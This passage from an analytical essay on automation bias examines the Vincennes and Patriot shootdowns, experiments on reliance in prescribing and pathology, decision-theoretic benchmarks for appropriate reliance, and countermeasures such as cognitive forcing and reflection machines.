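Independent information helps an operator only if she can get it before she has to decide. In January 2020 an Iranian air defence crew shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 outside Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. Bode and Watts report that the plane's speed, altitude and position in a civilian corridor should have identified it as an airliner. But the crew had no good picture of the other traffic, couldn't reach their superiors because of jamming or a crowded network, and had about ten seconds to interpret the radar data.

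Official inquiries into two older shootdowns make it easier to say what information existed and who could have accessed it. Most of it was on board the ship in one case, while the crew in the other had almost nothing except the system's classification.

### The USS Vincennes, 3 July 1988

The Vincennes was an American cruiser with Aegis, a system that combines radar, computers and weapons to track and engage many targets at once. On the morning of 3 July it was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz. Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai at 10:17 local time from Bandar Abbas, a joint civilian and military airport, and flew towards the ship. Seven minutes later the Vincennes shot the plane down with two missiles, killing all 290 people on board.

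The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) describes what led the crew to think the airliner was a fighter. Iran had recently moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas, and intelligence had warned of an attack around the 4 July weekend. The aircraft kept closing and didn't answer radio warnings. Then an operator's device briefly picked up a transponder code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14s. He announced an F-14, and the crew labelled the aircraft as one in the system. One officer suggested that it might be a commercial flight, but nobody else questioned the identification.

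The unanswered warnings were weaker evidence than they seemed. An airliner might not be listening to the distress frequencies, and the inquiry found that the Navy's standard warnings did not make clear which aircraft they were meant for, so the crew should have expected roughly the same silence from an airliner or a military plane.

The F-14 code appeared only once. The ship's main identification system recorded only a civilian code from this aircraft. The operator had pointed his device at the airport and had to move its range setting by hand to follow the plane as it flew away, so the device may have picked up a military aircraft on the ground. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp, relying on a 1991 account by Rochlin, state that this happened, whereas the officers who reviewed the inquiry called it plausible and said that nobody could verify the source of the code. The civilian code did not prove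 that the aircraft was civilian either, since Iranian military aircraft sometimes used such codes.

The altitude should have been easier to check. In the last half minute or so before the captain, Will Rogers, decided to fire, a petty officer reported that the aircraft was descending, as it might in an attack. The ship's recordings show that it climbed steadily to 13,500 feet, and the consoles displayed this. But the large screens that Rogers and his senior officers watched could not show altitude in real time. Rogers was concentrating on the gunboats and left the air picture to an adviser. The adviser did not look at the console directly in front of him, and said afterwards that he had "no reason to doubt" the people reporting to him.

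Three other crew members supported the report of a descent. Admiral William Crowe, then the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his review that it was unclear whether they had reached this conclusion independently. If they were only repeating what they had heard over the ship's internal circuit, their agreement gave the captain no additional evidence.

It is still uncertain why anyone reported a descent. Navy medical specialists attributed the report to stress and "scenario fulfillment", in which a person who is sure what is happening rejects data that don't fit. Bode and Watts attribute it to a change of track number. On their account, Aegis first gave the airliner the number 4474, then automatically changed it to 4131 and gave 4474 to an American plane that was landing on a carrier. Someone who looked up the old number would have found an aircraft that was descending. If so,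 a colleague who double-checked by typing in the same number would have made the same mistake.

The timetable on board was a separate source whose errors were independent of the radar's, but it wasn't a very good source that morning. American ships had received a message in late June listing the flight, which was due to leave at 9:50. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp write that an operator briefly consulted the schedule but missed the flight, partly because the area's four time zones confused him, and that the ship's sharp turns sent the papers flying. The inquiry confirms that a hard turn at 30 knots threw books and loose equipment off the desks. The plane was also 27 minutes late, and Crowe counted the delay against the plane because no scheduled flight was due to leave at that time.

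The frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles away, received the same radar data over a data link. According to Bode and Watts, its captain held fire because the aircraft had not behaved like a combat aircraft, and his specialists identified its commercial code at almost the moment the Vincennes launched. A radar fault would have misled both ships, so the Sides was not an independent source about the radar. But the radar was right, and the mistakes were in how the Vincennes's crew read it. The Sides's crew was much more independent about those mistakes, because they had not heard the shouted reports and were not in the middle of a gunfight.

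About seven minutes passed between the first radar detection and the decision to fire, but Rogers learned of a possible threat only about four minutes before the decision. Once the aircraft was about ten miles away, he had less than a minute. Even in the last half minute, his adviser could have checked the altitude with a glance at the console. Working out the timetable or asking the crew of the Sides for their assessment of the aircraft would have taken longer.

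The officers who reviewed the inquiry disagreed about whether the glance would have changed anything. General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, thought the report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal". Crowe thought it unlikely to have settled the issue, because an aircraft at 13,000 feet could still have attacked within the next nine miles. Crist gave the adviser a letter of censure, which the Secretary of Defense withdrew on Crowe's recommendation.

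Commentators disagree just as much about the diagnosis. When parts of the inquiry leaked, Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* reported that the blame had fallen on the operators, not Aegis. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, call the shootdown an example of bias against automation, on the grounds that Aegis had correctly identified a civilian aircraft and the crew failed to take this in. Bode and Watts mention that some call it "under-trust", but they blame the complexity of the interaction between people and machine. Kahn and colleagues probably credit Aegis with too much. Crowe wrote that nobody had ever advertised it as able to identify the type of aircraft it was tracking. It displayed a code and an altitude, and people had to infer the type of aircraft from those.

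The altitude mistake is hard to call automation bias, because the adviser followed a colleague and ignored the system. The F-14 label is a better candidate, because the crew trusted one reading from one device over the rest of the evidence. But the device supplied only a code, which an operator interpreted as "F-14". After the crew entered that label into the system, anyone who read it on a screen was seeing the crew's own conclusion, presented with the authority of a computer.

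### The Patriot battery, 22 March 2003

In the first days of the Iraq war, an American Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning to its base, killing both airmen. Patriot is a ground-based system that detects incoming aircraft and missiles and can fire at them. The crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol appeared indicating an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, coming straight at them. They had about one minute to decide whether to fire.

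They did check the aircraft's identity. The battery sent an IFF ("identification friend or foe") signal, which a friendly aircraft should answer automatically, but received no reply. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the Royal Air Force inquiry, the Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure, that did not show up in the cockpit.

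Patriot's computer classified missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of an identification friend or foe (IFF) response, so a crew that took the missing response as confirmation would have counted the same evidence twice. The other criteria were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and the Tornado met them when it began its descent. The inquiry thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have.

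The battery could have tried another form of IFF, an unencrypted code called Mode 1 that all coalition aircraft used, but nobody had loaded the codes. The inquiry concluded that this made the accident more likely. The codes might not have saved this aircraft, however, because both kinds of reply came from the same box on the same power supply, and a power failure could have stopped both.

Most of the information that contradicted the screen was held elsewhere. The Tornado was following the published height and speed for a return to its base, and battalion headquarters had access to a wider picture of the airspace. But the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The inquiry thought a better picture would probably have helped them recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken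 IFF.

Waiting to fire might also have helped, because the inquiry found that the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. A later reading from the same radar can be a useful check if the cause of the computer's error is gone. But waiting could have killed the crew if the target had been a real anti-radiation missile.

Coco (2023), in *Exploring the Impact of Automation Bias and Complacency on Individual Criminal Responsibility*, notes that people often cite this shootdown as an example of automation bias, and writes that the operators could have overridden the machine but chose to trust it, partly because they lacked proper training. Kahn and colleagues place more responsibility on the Army. Its guidance made automatic engagement the default, its training consisted of rote drills, and Patriot had done well in the 1991 Gulf War. These factors encouraged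 crews to react quickly and trust the system without question. The Tornado shootdown was one of three friendly-fire incidents involving Patriot in 2003. A 2005 review by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, criticised the system's operating philosophy, displays and software.

The official findings are less critical of the crew. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command concluded the crew had fired in perceived self-defence and within their procedures and rules of engagement. Caplin (2004), the British defence minister who announced the results to Parliament, said no single cause was to blame. The Ministry of Defence summary describes the crew as fully trained but adds that their training had focused on generic threats, not false alarms.

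Coco also defines automation bias as requiring available contrary evidence, so the diagnosis depends on whether the crew could have got an answer through the neighbouring battery within a minute. Perhaps they could have, but the inquiry's summary doesn't say so, and it lists the missing equipment as a separate contributory factor. Without that answer, they look more like the inspector who had no manifest than the one who ignored hers. Their training may well have made them too trusting, but a more sceptical crew would also have seen that symbol on the screen and heard nothing from the aircraft.

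Two of the recommendations that followed would have made a missing IFF reply more informative. The head of RAF Strike Command wanted a controller to test every aircraft's IFF after take-off, and wanted the Tornado's cockpit warning to come on whenever the equipment failed. If few friendly aircraft fly with a failed IFF, a missing reply is much better evidence that an approaching object is hostile.

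## When following the system is a bias and when it is reasonable

Anyone who relies on an imperfect system for long enough will follow it when it is wrong, as the Patriot crew did when they followed a wrong classification. How often people accept wrong advice doesn't show bias by itself. Researchers have to compare it with how often people would have accepted wrong advice if they had made the best use of the available information.

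### What the best use of the information would achieve

Studies of people working with AI typically define appropriate reliance as following the AI when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Nobody could do this reliably without knowing the answers in advance. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) objects that this definition fails to separate whether a person has a realistic idea of how often the AI is right from whether she makes the best decision given what she can see in the case.

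At the port, the software is right 99% of the time on dry containers and 59% of the time on refrigerated ones. An inspector who reads 90% of the X-rays correctly therefore does best by following the software on dry containers and her own reading on refrigerated ones. If their errors are independent, she will accept about 12 of the software's 30 mistakes in every 1,000 containers, most of them on dry containers, and reject about three of its correct outputs. By the usual definition, she will have relied on the software too much about 12 times and too little about three times, but nobody with her information could have done better on average.

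Guo and colleagues define reliance differently:

reliance level = p(she follows the AI | she and the AI disagree)

Cases of agreement don't count because they don't show which answer she relied on. Guo and colleagues then imagine a rational decision-maker who sees the case and both answers, knows how often each source is right in cases like it, and picks the better one. An operator over-relies if her reliance level is higher than this person's and under-relies if it is lower. The rational decision-maker's average result is the benchmark, and the baseline is the result of always following whichever source is better overall. At the port, the baseline is 30 errors per 1,000 containers and the benchmark is 14.5.

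| How she settles disagreements with the software | Share settled in its favour | Errors per 1,000 containers |
|---|---|---|
| Always trusts her own reading | 0% | 100 |
| Always follows the software | 100% | 30 |
| Follows it on dry containers only | 83% | 14.5 |
| Follows it in 83% of disagreements, picked at random | 83% | 42 |

The inspector in the bottom row has exactly the right reliance level, but she would make fewer mistakes if she always followed the software, because she can't tell when to overrule it. Guo and colleagues call this discrimination loss and measure it separately from reliance loss, which comes from following the AI too often or too rarely.

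They think the distinction resolves a contradiction in earlier research. People with an AI often do better than people alone but worse than the AI alone, which suggests they should follow it more. Yet researchers who apply the usual definition find that most of the loss comes from accepting wrong advice, which suggests people should follow it less. Both happen with the inspector who picks at random. About 25 of her 42 errors are wrong outputs she accepted, and 17 are correct ones she rejected. A researcher who counted them would conclude that she trusts the software too much, although following it every time would cut her errors to 30.

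The benchmark is demanding because the rational decision-maker knows the 59% figure, which the inspector may not have been told. If she falls short of the benchmark, better decisions were possible in principle, but she is biased only if she could reasonably have obtained and used the information she was missing.

### Mental shortcut or excessive trust

Jovchevski and colleagues find two explanations of automation bias in the psychological research. The first is that people use the system's cue as a mental shortcut to avoid the effort of checking. Skitka and her co-authors took this view in a 2000 paper, attributing the bias to limits on attention and thought rather than to a belief that computers know better. The second explanation, which Parasuraman and Manzey favour, is that operators trust the system more than its reliability warrants.

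Some evidence suggests that people trust automated aids too much. In a 2002 study by Dzindolet and colleagues, most participants expected an automated aid to do much better than a human one. When the experimenters explained why the automated aid might make mistakes, participants trusted it more, even though they knew it had made twice as many errors as they had.

Skitka's own results suggest that people follow a system for different reasons depending on how hard it is to check. In the 2000 study, people who believed that computers make better decisions were only slightly more likely to act on wrong outputs. In an earlier experiment, where all the relevant data were easy to see, the same belief strongly predicted whether people would follow the computer against the data. If an inspector releases a container with the cargo manifest open on her desk, she probably does so because she trusts the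 software, since checking would take little effort. If the manifest is in the next room, she may just not bother to fetch it.

### Weak and strong bias

Jovchevski and colleagues use the two explanations to distinguish two kinds of automation bias. In weak automation bias, the operator follows the system without consulting accessible evidence that contradicts it. In strong automation bias, she has attended to that evidence and follows the system anyway. An inspector who never looks at the manifest shows weak bias. She shows strong bias if she reads "cotton shirts" on the manifest, sees that the software has reported tiles, and still releases the container because she assumes the software knows best.

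They count evidence as accessible only if a person with the expertise her job requires could recognise that it contradicts the system when she gives it her full attention. A manifest in customs codes that the port never taught its inspectors to read would not count, even if they had it in front of them. Neither would a manifest that is unreasonably difficult to consult.

They regard weak bias as a kind of negligence. Strong bias involves deference, and a later section covers whether that deference is morally wrong. An employer should also respond to the two biases differently, by giving inspectors who don't read manifests a reason to read them, and giving those who read but disregard them a better idea of how often the software is wrong.

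### Pilots and prescribers who could have checked

In the best-known early experiment on following a faulty aid, Mosier, Palmer and Degani (1992), in *Electronic Checklists*, compared how crews in a flight simulator handled an engine shutdown with two kinds of electronic checklist and the traditional paper one. Jovchevski and colleagues report that 75% of pilots shut down the engine that was not on fire when an automated checklist wrongly advised it, compared with 25% of those using a paper checklist. The cockpit indicators showed the contrary information in both cases.

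The paper checklist indicates how many pilots would have chosen the wrong engine anyway, so the 50-point difference is better evidence of bias than the 75%. Mosier and colleagues thought that automating checklists discourages crews from gathering information, since they can read the state of the aircraft from the checklist without looking at the aircraft's own indications. If that is what happened, most of the bias was weak.

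Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, gave their participants an even clearer way to check. The 120 participants, all medical students in the last two years of their degrees at Australian universities, each worked through nine invented cases on a simulated prescribing system. Each case listed medicines to prescribe, one of which was unsafe for that patient. The system gave no alerts in three cases, correctly warned of the unsafe medicine in another three, and in the last three missed the unsafe medicine and warned against a safe one.

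The students could open a standard drug reference from the alert or from the prescribing screen. The experimenters told them that the alerts were highly accurate but occasionally wrong and that they should always double-check. If an alert and the reference disagreed, the students were to follow the reference.

| Alerts | Cases in which students missed the unsafe medicine | Cases in which students withheld the safe medicine |
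|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1% | 7.4% |
| Correct | 8.3% | 5.3% |
| Incorrect | 77.8% | 64.3% |

A student who made the best use of the reference would have made almost no errors in any row, so a high rate of following wrong advice indicates bias here. But the bias accounts for only part of the errors. Students missed half of the unsafe medicines even when they had no alerts and the experimenters had advised them to use the reference. Incorrect alerts raised the share of unsafe medicines they missed by about 29 percentage points and the share of safe medicines they withheld by about 57 points.

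The students could have checked the warning in the reference before withholding the medicine. Withholding a medicine after a warning is not always the cautious choice, because patients can also come to harm without the medicines they need.

Lyell and colleagues found no significant effect from interrupting the students or giving them longer cases. This is a little surprising, since the shortcut explanation suggests that busier people take more shortcuts. The students were also inexperienced and were treating fictional patients, so practising doctors might do better.

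Jovchevski and colleagues cite the study as an example of weak bias, partly because people who make commission errors tend to look up less of the information that could correct them. However, Lyell and colleagues mention other studies in which some people looked at everything they needed and still followed the wrong advice, an effect known as "looking but not seeing". An inspector could look at the words "cotton shirts" without thinking of the tiles. Her error would resemble strong bias because she had looked at the evidence, but its cause may be inattention. A record of which documents she opened would not show whether she was biased or inattentive.

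### Pathologists who changed their answers

To demonstrate strong bias, an experimenter needs to know what the operator would have decided alone. Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024), in *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, tried to find this out by having 28 pathologists and other pathology staff estimate the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. Two weeks later, the participants judged the same images again with an estimate from a real AI program. The program was very accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on many of the others. In each round, half the images had a ten-second time limit.

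An estimate counted as correct if it was on the right side of 25%, the minimum needed for direct DNA sequencing. In 67 of the 560 estimates made with the AI, participants switched to the AI's side of this threshold. The switch corrected a mistake in 29 of these cases and replaced a correct estimate with a wrong one in the other 38. Those 38 cases give the study's automation bias rate of about 7% of all estimates made with the AI, and Jovchevski and colleagues treat them as a close match for strong bias.

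The 7% figure is hard to interpret. It is a share of all the estimates, including those where the AI was right and so could not have misled anyone. It would be higher as a share of the cases in which a correct expert received wrong advice. But some of the 38 changes may have had nothing to do with the AI. A pathologist who estimates 24% one day could easily say 27% two weeks later, and no group judged the images twice without help, so we can't tell how often that happens.

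The participants also probably did not overrule a judgement they still held. The contrary information they had was the image and an estimate from two weeks earlier, which they had probably forgotten. Someone who looks at the AI's number first and never forms a fresh view is closer to showing weak bias.

Whether the AI helped depends on how one scores the estimates. Their average distance from the truth fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the time limit and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. But by the 25% criterion, moving to the AI's side of the line spoiled nine more judgements than it corrected, though with numbers this small the difference could be due to chance. This study illustrates why Guo and colleagues require researchers to specify how they will score decisions before they work out a benchmark.

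Participants gave up a correct judgement equally often with and without the time limit, in 19 of 280 estimates in each condition. But when they did so under the time limit, their answers were off by about 28 points on average, compared with 19 without it.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), a later paper on the same experiment, looked for anchoring, the tendency to give too much weight to the first information one receives. It found that the AI's estimate influenced the final answer almost as much as the participant's own earlier estimate did. On average, participants moved about halfway towards the AI's estimate.

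But half may not be too much. The paper itself cites research according to which giving 50% weight to independent, well-meant advice is generally rational, and people usually move only about 30% of the way. More precisely, suppose that the errors of a person and her adviser are independent and neither tends to guess too high or too low. If the typical sizes of their errors, measured as standard deviations, are h and a, the best weight to give the advice is

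h² ÷ (h² + a²)

The best weight to give an adviser's estimate is one half if the adviser and the person are equally accurate. It rises to four fifths if the adviser's errors are half as large as the person's, and falls to one fifth if they are twice as large. The pathologists should therefore have moved most of the way toward the AI's estimate on the images it read well, and hardly at all on those it read badly. They moved halfway on average, but that average doesn't show whether they adjusted in this way from image to image.

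### The unsure operator

A reviewer objected to Jovchevski and colleagues that the pathologists who gave up a correct judgement may not have been very confident in it, and that their experience may have suggested the AI was better than they were. In that case, following the AI was rational, not biased. The only clear cases of strong bias would be people who were sure the system was wrong but followed it anyway, and it is not obvious that such people exist.

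The 2026 pathology paper by Rosbach and colleagues gives the objection some support. Participants who were more experienced, or more confident when working alone, relied less on the AI. We would expect this if unsure people defer for good reasons, but also if they are just easier to mislead. Other findings on experience are mixed. In a 2023 study of mammograms by Dratsch and colleagues, wrong AI advice made radiologists at every level of experience less accurate, and the less experienced seemed more likely to follow it. In Mosier's 1998 study, experienced pilots were more prone to omission errors than inexperienced ones.

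Jovchevski and colleagues first reply that trust is well calibrated when it matches what the system can do. How sure the operator feels may explain why she trusts the system, but it is not part of what makes her trust right or wrong.

An operator who disagrees with a system has to choose between two sources, and her confidence may be evidence of her own accuracy. Suppose an AI is right 75% of the time on a yes-or-no question where the two answers are equally common. A pathologist is right 90% of the time when she feels sure and 60% when she doesn't, and her errors are independent of the AI's. If they disagree when she feels sure, the AI has a 25% chance of being right. If they disagree when she is unsure, the chance is 67%, and she should follow the AI. So a pathologist whose confidence tracks her accuracy should let it affect how much she defers.

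Jovchevski and colleagues also propose to judge whether trust is calibrated by checking whether the resulting decisions were correct, setting aside factors such as time pressure. This can work over many decisions if there is a benchmark to compare them with. It can't work for individual decisions, because even the best policy produces some errors.

Jovchevski and colleagues' second reply is an example in which a loan officer assesses a small-business owner whose income varies for legitimate reasons. He judges her likely to repay, but rates his confidence at only two out of four. An AI scoring system labels her high-risk. The officer knows that people with irregular income from gig work are under-represented in the data behind the system, but he follows the system anyway and records that it has generally served him well. Jovchevski and colleagues say that if the decision turns out to be wrong,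 we may call it biased, even though he trusted the system more than himself. Their reason is that he had good grounds not to trust it that much in this case.

The example refutes the claim that low confidence always makes deference rational. The officer relied on the system's general record despite having an undercutting defeater, a reason to doubt that the record applied to this applicant, much as an inspector might apply the 97% figure to a refrigerated container. But whether the officer was biased can't depend on whether the decision turned out to be wrong, because he would have ignored the warning for the same bad reason even if the applicant had defaulted.

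The example is also inconclusive without accuracy figures for the officer and the system. Knowing that gig workers are under-represented, the officer should expect the system to be less accurate on them than usual, but it might still be more accurate than he is. If it judges 70% of gig workers correctly and he is right in 60% of the cases he is unsure about, he should still follow it. He is biased if he follows it without considering which of them is more accurate, or despite having reason to think it is less accurate than he is on such applicants.

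Jovchevski and colleagues cite more direct support from a 2024 experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues, in which participants played a game and chose whether to cooperate with another player. They saw the other player's past choices and predicted that player's next one. In the fourth of six rounds, some participants received advice labeled as coming from an AI or an expert. Among participants who thought the other player very likely to refuse, 6% of those without advice cooperated, compared with 44% of those advised to cooperate by an "AI". The same advice from an "expert" had no significant effect.

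These participants were confident in their judgement, since they had chosen "very likely", and they could not tell from the label alone how accurate the advice had been. So strong bias probably exists, although more than half of the participants kept to their own judgement. Some of the others may have believed, without grounds, that the AI had information they lacked, which is not quite the same as ignoring the evidence.

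The reply therefore shows that strong bias is possible and that lack of confidence doesn't excuse it, but not that the 38 changed judgements in the pathology study are examples of it. To establish that, we would need to know how sure each participant was, how accurate participants were at that level of confidence, and what they could tell about the AI's accuracy on the image they were judging.

### Rejecting good advice

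People also make the opposite mistake of not using automation that does better than its operators. Researchers have called this "disuse", and more recent work studies a form of it called algorithm aversion. According to Jovchevski and colleagues, who cite a 2015 study by Dietvorst and others, people who have seen an algorithm make a mistake often discount or override it, even when it demonstrably does better than they do.

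An error usually justifies only a small loss of trust. Suppose the port tested its software on 300 containers and found three mistakes. An inspector who then sees it make another should raise her estimate of its error rate from 1% to about 1.3%, which gives her little reason to stop relying on it.

Both experiments with medical participants found signs of under-reliance. In the prescribing study, students overrode a correct alert in 8.3% of cases, although the drug reference would have confirmed the alert. Rosbach and colleagues observed that pathologists were mostly unwilling to adopt a recommendation, correct or not, that contradicted their first judgement. The researchers suggest that automation bias may not be the main bias when doctors work with AI.

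An operator can make both mistakes at once. Suppose an inspector distrusts the software on dry containers because they look easy, but follows it on refrigerated ones because she finds them confusing. She would make about 116 errors per 1,000 containers, more than she would without the software.

### Do people and AI do better together?

One reason to keep a person in the decision is the hope that the person and the AI will do better together than either would alone. Guo and colleagues call this complementary performance and write that in many studies the team did worse than the AI by itself. They re-examined three well-regarded experiments and found specific sources of loss in each that the original interpretations left out.

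The prescribing study can be used to work out roughly when the hope is realistic. Students missed 8.3% of unsafe medicines with correct alerts and 77.8% with incorrect ones. Someone who obeyed the alerts blindly would have missed none in the first case and all of them in the second. If the alerts are correct in a share p of cases, the rates at which unsafe medicines get through are

students with alerts: 8.3% × p + 77.8% × (1 − p)

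alerts alone: 100% × (1 − p)

Students without alerts missed 49.1%. Students with alerts therefore do better than students alone if the alerts are correct in more than about 41% of cases, and better than the alerts alone if the alerts are correct in less than about 73%. If the alerts are correct in 95% of cases, students with alerts miss about 12%, far less than the 49% they miss alone but more than the 5% that the alerts miss.

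The calculation assumes that students would behave the same way however reliable the alerts were, and they might not. It also counts only missed medicines. Still, it suggests why people so often make a good system worse. As the system improves, it makes fewer mistakes for them to catch and produces more correct outputs for them to reject.

Unless the alerts were perfect, a rational student would have been more accurate than the alerts, because students could always check the drug reference. In the pathology experiment, the AI brought participants closer to the truth on average than unaided pathologists, but this result doesn't compare them with the AI alone.

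For an inspector who sees only "release", the benchmark and the baseline are the same. Guo and colleagues say that explanations don't raise the benchmark either, because a rational decision-maker who already has the case and the AI's answer learns nothing new from them. Explanations may still help real people, who overlook some of the information they have.

Error rates from the prescribing and pathology experiments may not apply to language models. The aids in those experiments produced warnings and numbers, while a language model can also give fluent reasons for a wrong answer, which may make the answer harder to reject.

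### The dispute over Lavender

Whether following a system counts as bias depends heavily on facts outside the decision itself, as with Lavender, the Israeli targeting system discussed in the first section. The journalist Yuval Abraham reported in 2024 that analysts often approved its targets within seconds. The Israeli military disputed such reports that April, saying that it does not use an AI system to identify militants, that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that its rules require analysts to examine each target independently.

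Analysts may not have time for an independent examination even when a rule requires one. Jovchevski and colleagues rule out automation bias only to the extent that analysts lacked this time, and they don't claim to know how much time each analyst had.

The bias was weak if analysts had the time and the intelligence files to check a target but approved it without looking. It was strong if they looked, found evidence that the person was a civilian, and approved the strike because they trusted the system more than the evidence. But an analyst could also approve a target against the evidence because he was ordered to, or because he did not care enough about approving a target wrongly. Neither reason has much to do with how reliable he thought the system was.

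To tell these cases apart, investigators would need to know what information the analysts could access, how long it took to read, how many targets their commanders expected them to process, and what happened to analysts who took longer. They would also need to know how often a proper check led to a rejection. If analysts who had time to check rejected one target in ten, quick approval let through mistakes that a proper check could have caught, and investigators would still need to establish who was responsible for the speed.

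An analyst with no time and no contrary evidence would not be biased in approving a target, but his approval would not necessarily be reasonable. As with the benefit payments, if wrongly approving a target is 20 times as bad as wrongly rejecting one, he should approve only if the target is more than about 95% likely to be correct. He may not know whether the system is right that often.

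## Measures meant to help operators question a system

Researchers have proposed several kinds of measures against automation bias. Some make operators pay more attention to evidence they already have, some tell them where the system tends to fail, and some give them independent information about the case. One kind can't make up for the lack of another, just as giving more time to an analyst who approves a target within seconds won't make up for poor information or the lack of a reason to care.

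Any of these measures could help the inspector who has a manifest on her desk. The inspector who sees only the word "release" has nothing else to pay attention to, so measures that direct her attention can't help her, though the other two kinds could.

### Warnings, training and accountability

The easiest measure is to warn operators that the system makes mistakes. Participants in the simulated flights and the prescribing study received this warning, and many followed wrong advice anyway. The warning wasn't enough, though they might have done worse without it. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) describes the benefits of training overseers as inconsistent.

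Telling people about a system can also make them trust it more, as happened in a randomised survey experiment with psychiatric staff, *Receiving Information on Machine Learning‐Based Clinical Decision Support Systems in Psychiatric Services*. More trust is a good result if staff had trusted the systems too little, but it works against the aim of a course meant to reduce automation bias.

More specific training should help more. An inspector who learns that the software is right about only 59% of refrigerated containers can rely on her own reading of the image for those, which in the earlier example cut errors from 30 to 14.5 per 1,000 containers. An inspector without an image can't do this, but she would know which containers to have opened if the crew has time.

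Holding people accountable gives them a reason to check. Jovchevski and colleagues report that Skitka and her co-authors found fewer commission and omission errors when participants were accountable for accuracy or for their overall performance. Participants made more errors when they were accountable only for following the target with the joystick, or for nothing. A port that judges inspectors by containers per hour should therefore not expect them to read manifests. It could also discourage them from checking by requiring a written justification only when they overrule the software. Accountability for accuracy gives an inspector without a manifest a reason to check, but the inspector still has nothing to check the software's output against.

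### Deciding before seeing the advice

Cognitive forcing means designing an interface so that people have to think before they can accept advice. For example, they may have to give their own answer first, or wait before the system's answer appears. An inspector who has already chosen "open" will at least notice if the software disagrees, and her first answer is independent of its output.

The best-known test is *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca et al., 2021), which showed people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with one of similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Of the 199 participants analysed, some saw the AI's suggestion with a simple explanation, while others used a forcing design.

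| | No AI | AI with simple explanation | AI with forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Chose the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Cognitive forcing clearly reduced overreliance, but people still did much worse on cases the AI got wrong than people who had no AI. It also didn't significantly improve overall accuracy. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) notes that forcing also made people rely less on correct outputs.

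The AI was right on three quarters of the meals, so a rough estimate from the table is that people chose the right ingredient on about 72% of those meals with simple explanations and 67% with forcing. If people's success rates when the AI was right and when it was wrong stayed the same regardless of its overall accuracy, forcing would help only when the AI was right less than about 79% of the time. With an AI that was right 95% of the time, people would score about 65% with forcing and 69% without it. These differences are small and could be due to chance, but they fit the calculation from the prescribing study, in which human checks helped less as the alerts improved.

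Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex, and they liked and trusted them slightly, but not significantly, less. People who liked or trusted the AI more tended to do worse when it was wrong, so a firm that chose its interface based on users' preferences might well choose a worse one.

Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots, cites a study with 373 participants in which three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations about the risk of violence by psychiatric patients. The designs failed particularly among participants who don't enjoy effortful thinking. *Who Does What?* cites research in which forcing may have made automation bias worse.

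Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, tested cognitive forcing on longer AI outputs. Each of the 214 participants reviewed five AI-written plans and the drafts based on them, such as a summary of a news article. Three of the plans each contained a deliberate error, such as a missing step. Before giving feedback, some participants had to identify the assumptions behind a step in the plan, some had to consider what would happen if a crucial step changed, some did both, and a control group did neither.

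Participants who looked for assumptions accepted faulty work least often, and those who considered changes accepted it most often. These two groups differed significantly from each other, but neither differed significantly from the control group. The abstract's claim that looking for assumptions "most effectively reduced overreliance" is therefore too strong, because looking for assumptions may have worked no better than asking nothing.

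A further analysis, which adjusts for differences between participants and tasks, is hard to interpret because it contradicts the raw results. It ranks the assumptions group lowest for accuracy instead of highest, and it reverses which tasks were harder. Someone may have coded right answers as wrong. If so, the assumptions group did beat the control group on accuracy, but it would be unwise to rely on this until someone has checked the coding.

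Participants rated the two exercises together as more helpful than either alone, although the combination didn't significantly reduce overreliance.

*Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI! (2023)* raises a more basic objection, that existing forcing designs still explain only the machine's own decision. It proposes support built around the hypotheses a person is considering. At the port, the software might show which features of the image fit tiles and which fit cigarettes, instead of giving reasons for "release". The inspector would still depend on the software's reading of the image if she couldn't see those features herself.

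### Reflection machines

Jovchevski and colleagues propose two designs to counter strong automation bias, in which an operator has seen the contrary evidence and follows the system anyway. One is the reflection machine, which Haselager and others have developed for medical decision aids. Before the operator acts on an output, it presents questions such as why the system made this recommendation, whether another interpretation is possible, or what the system may have overlooked. It can also flag inconsistent data or an unusual patient.

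Operators may come to rely on the reflection machine as uncritically as they relied on the original system. Jovchevski and colleagues think this risk is limited because a reflection machine asks questions rather than stating facts. But pointing out that a patient is unusual does convey a fact, probably the most useful one on the list. A doctor who gets used to such prompts may stop looking for unusual features when no prompt appears, which is how omission errors happen. A machine that only asked "Are you sure?" would avoid this problem but give her no information.

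Proponents of reflection machines accept that operators may learn to answer the questions mechanically. They suggest unpredictable follow-up questions that respond to what the operator wrote, which language models could generate. However, an operator and a model that interact every day may adapt to each other until the questions no longer challenge the operator. Reflection machines are also unsuitable for decisions that people have to make within seconds.

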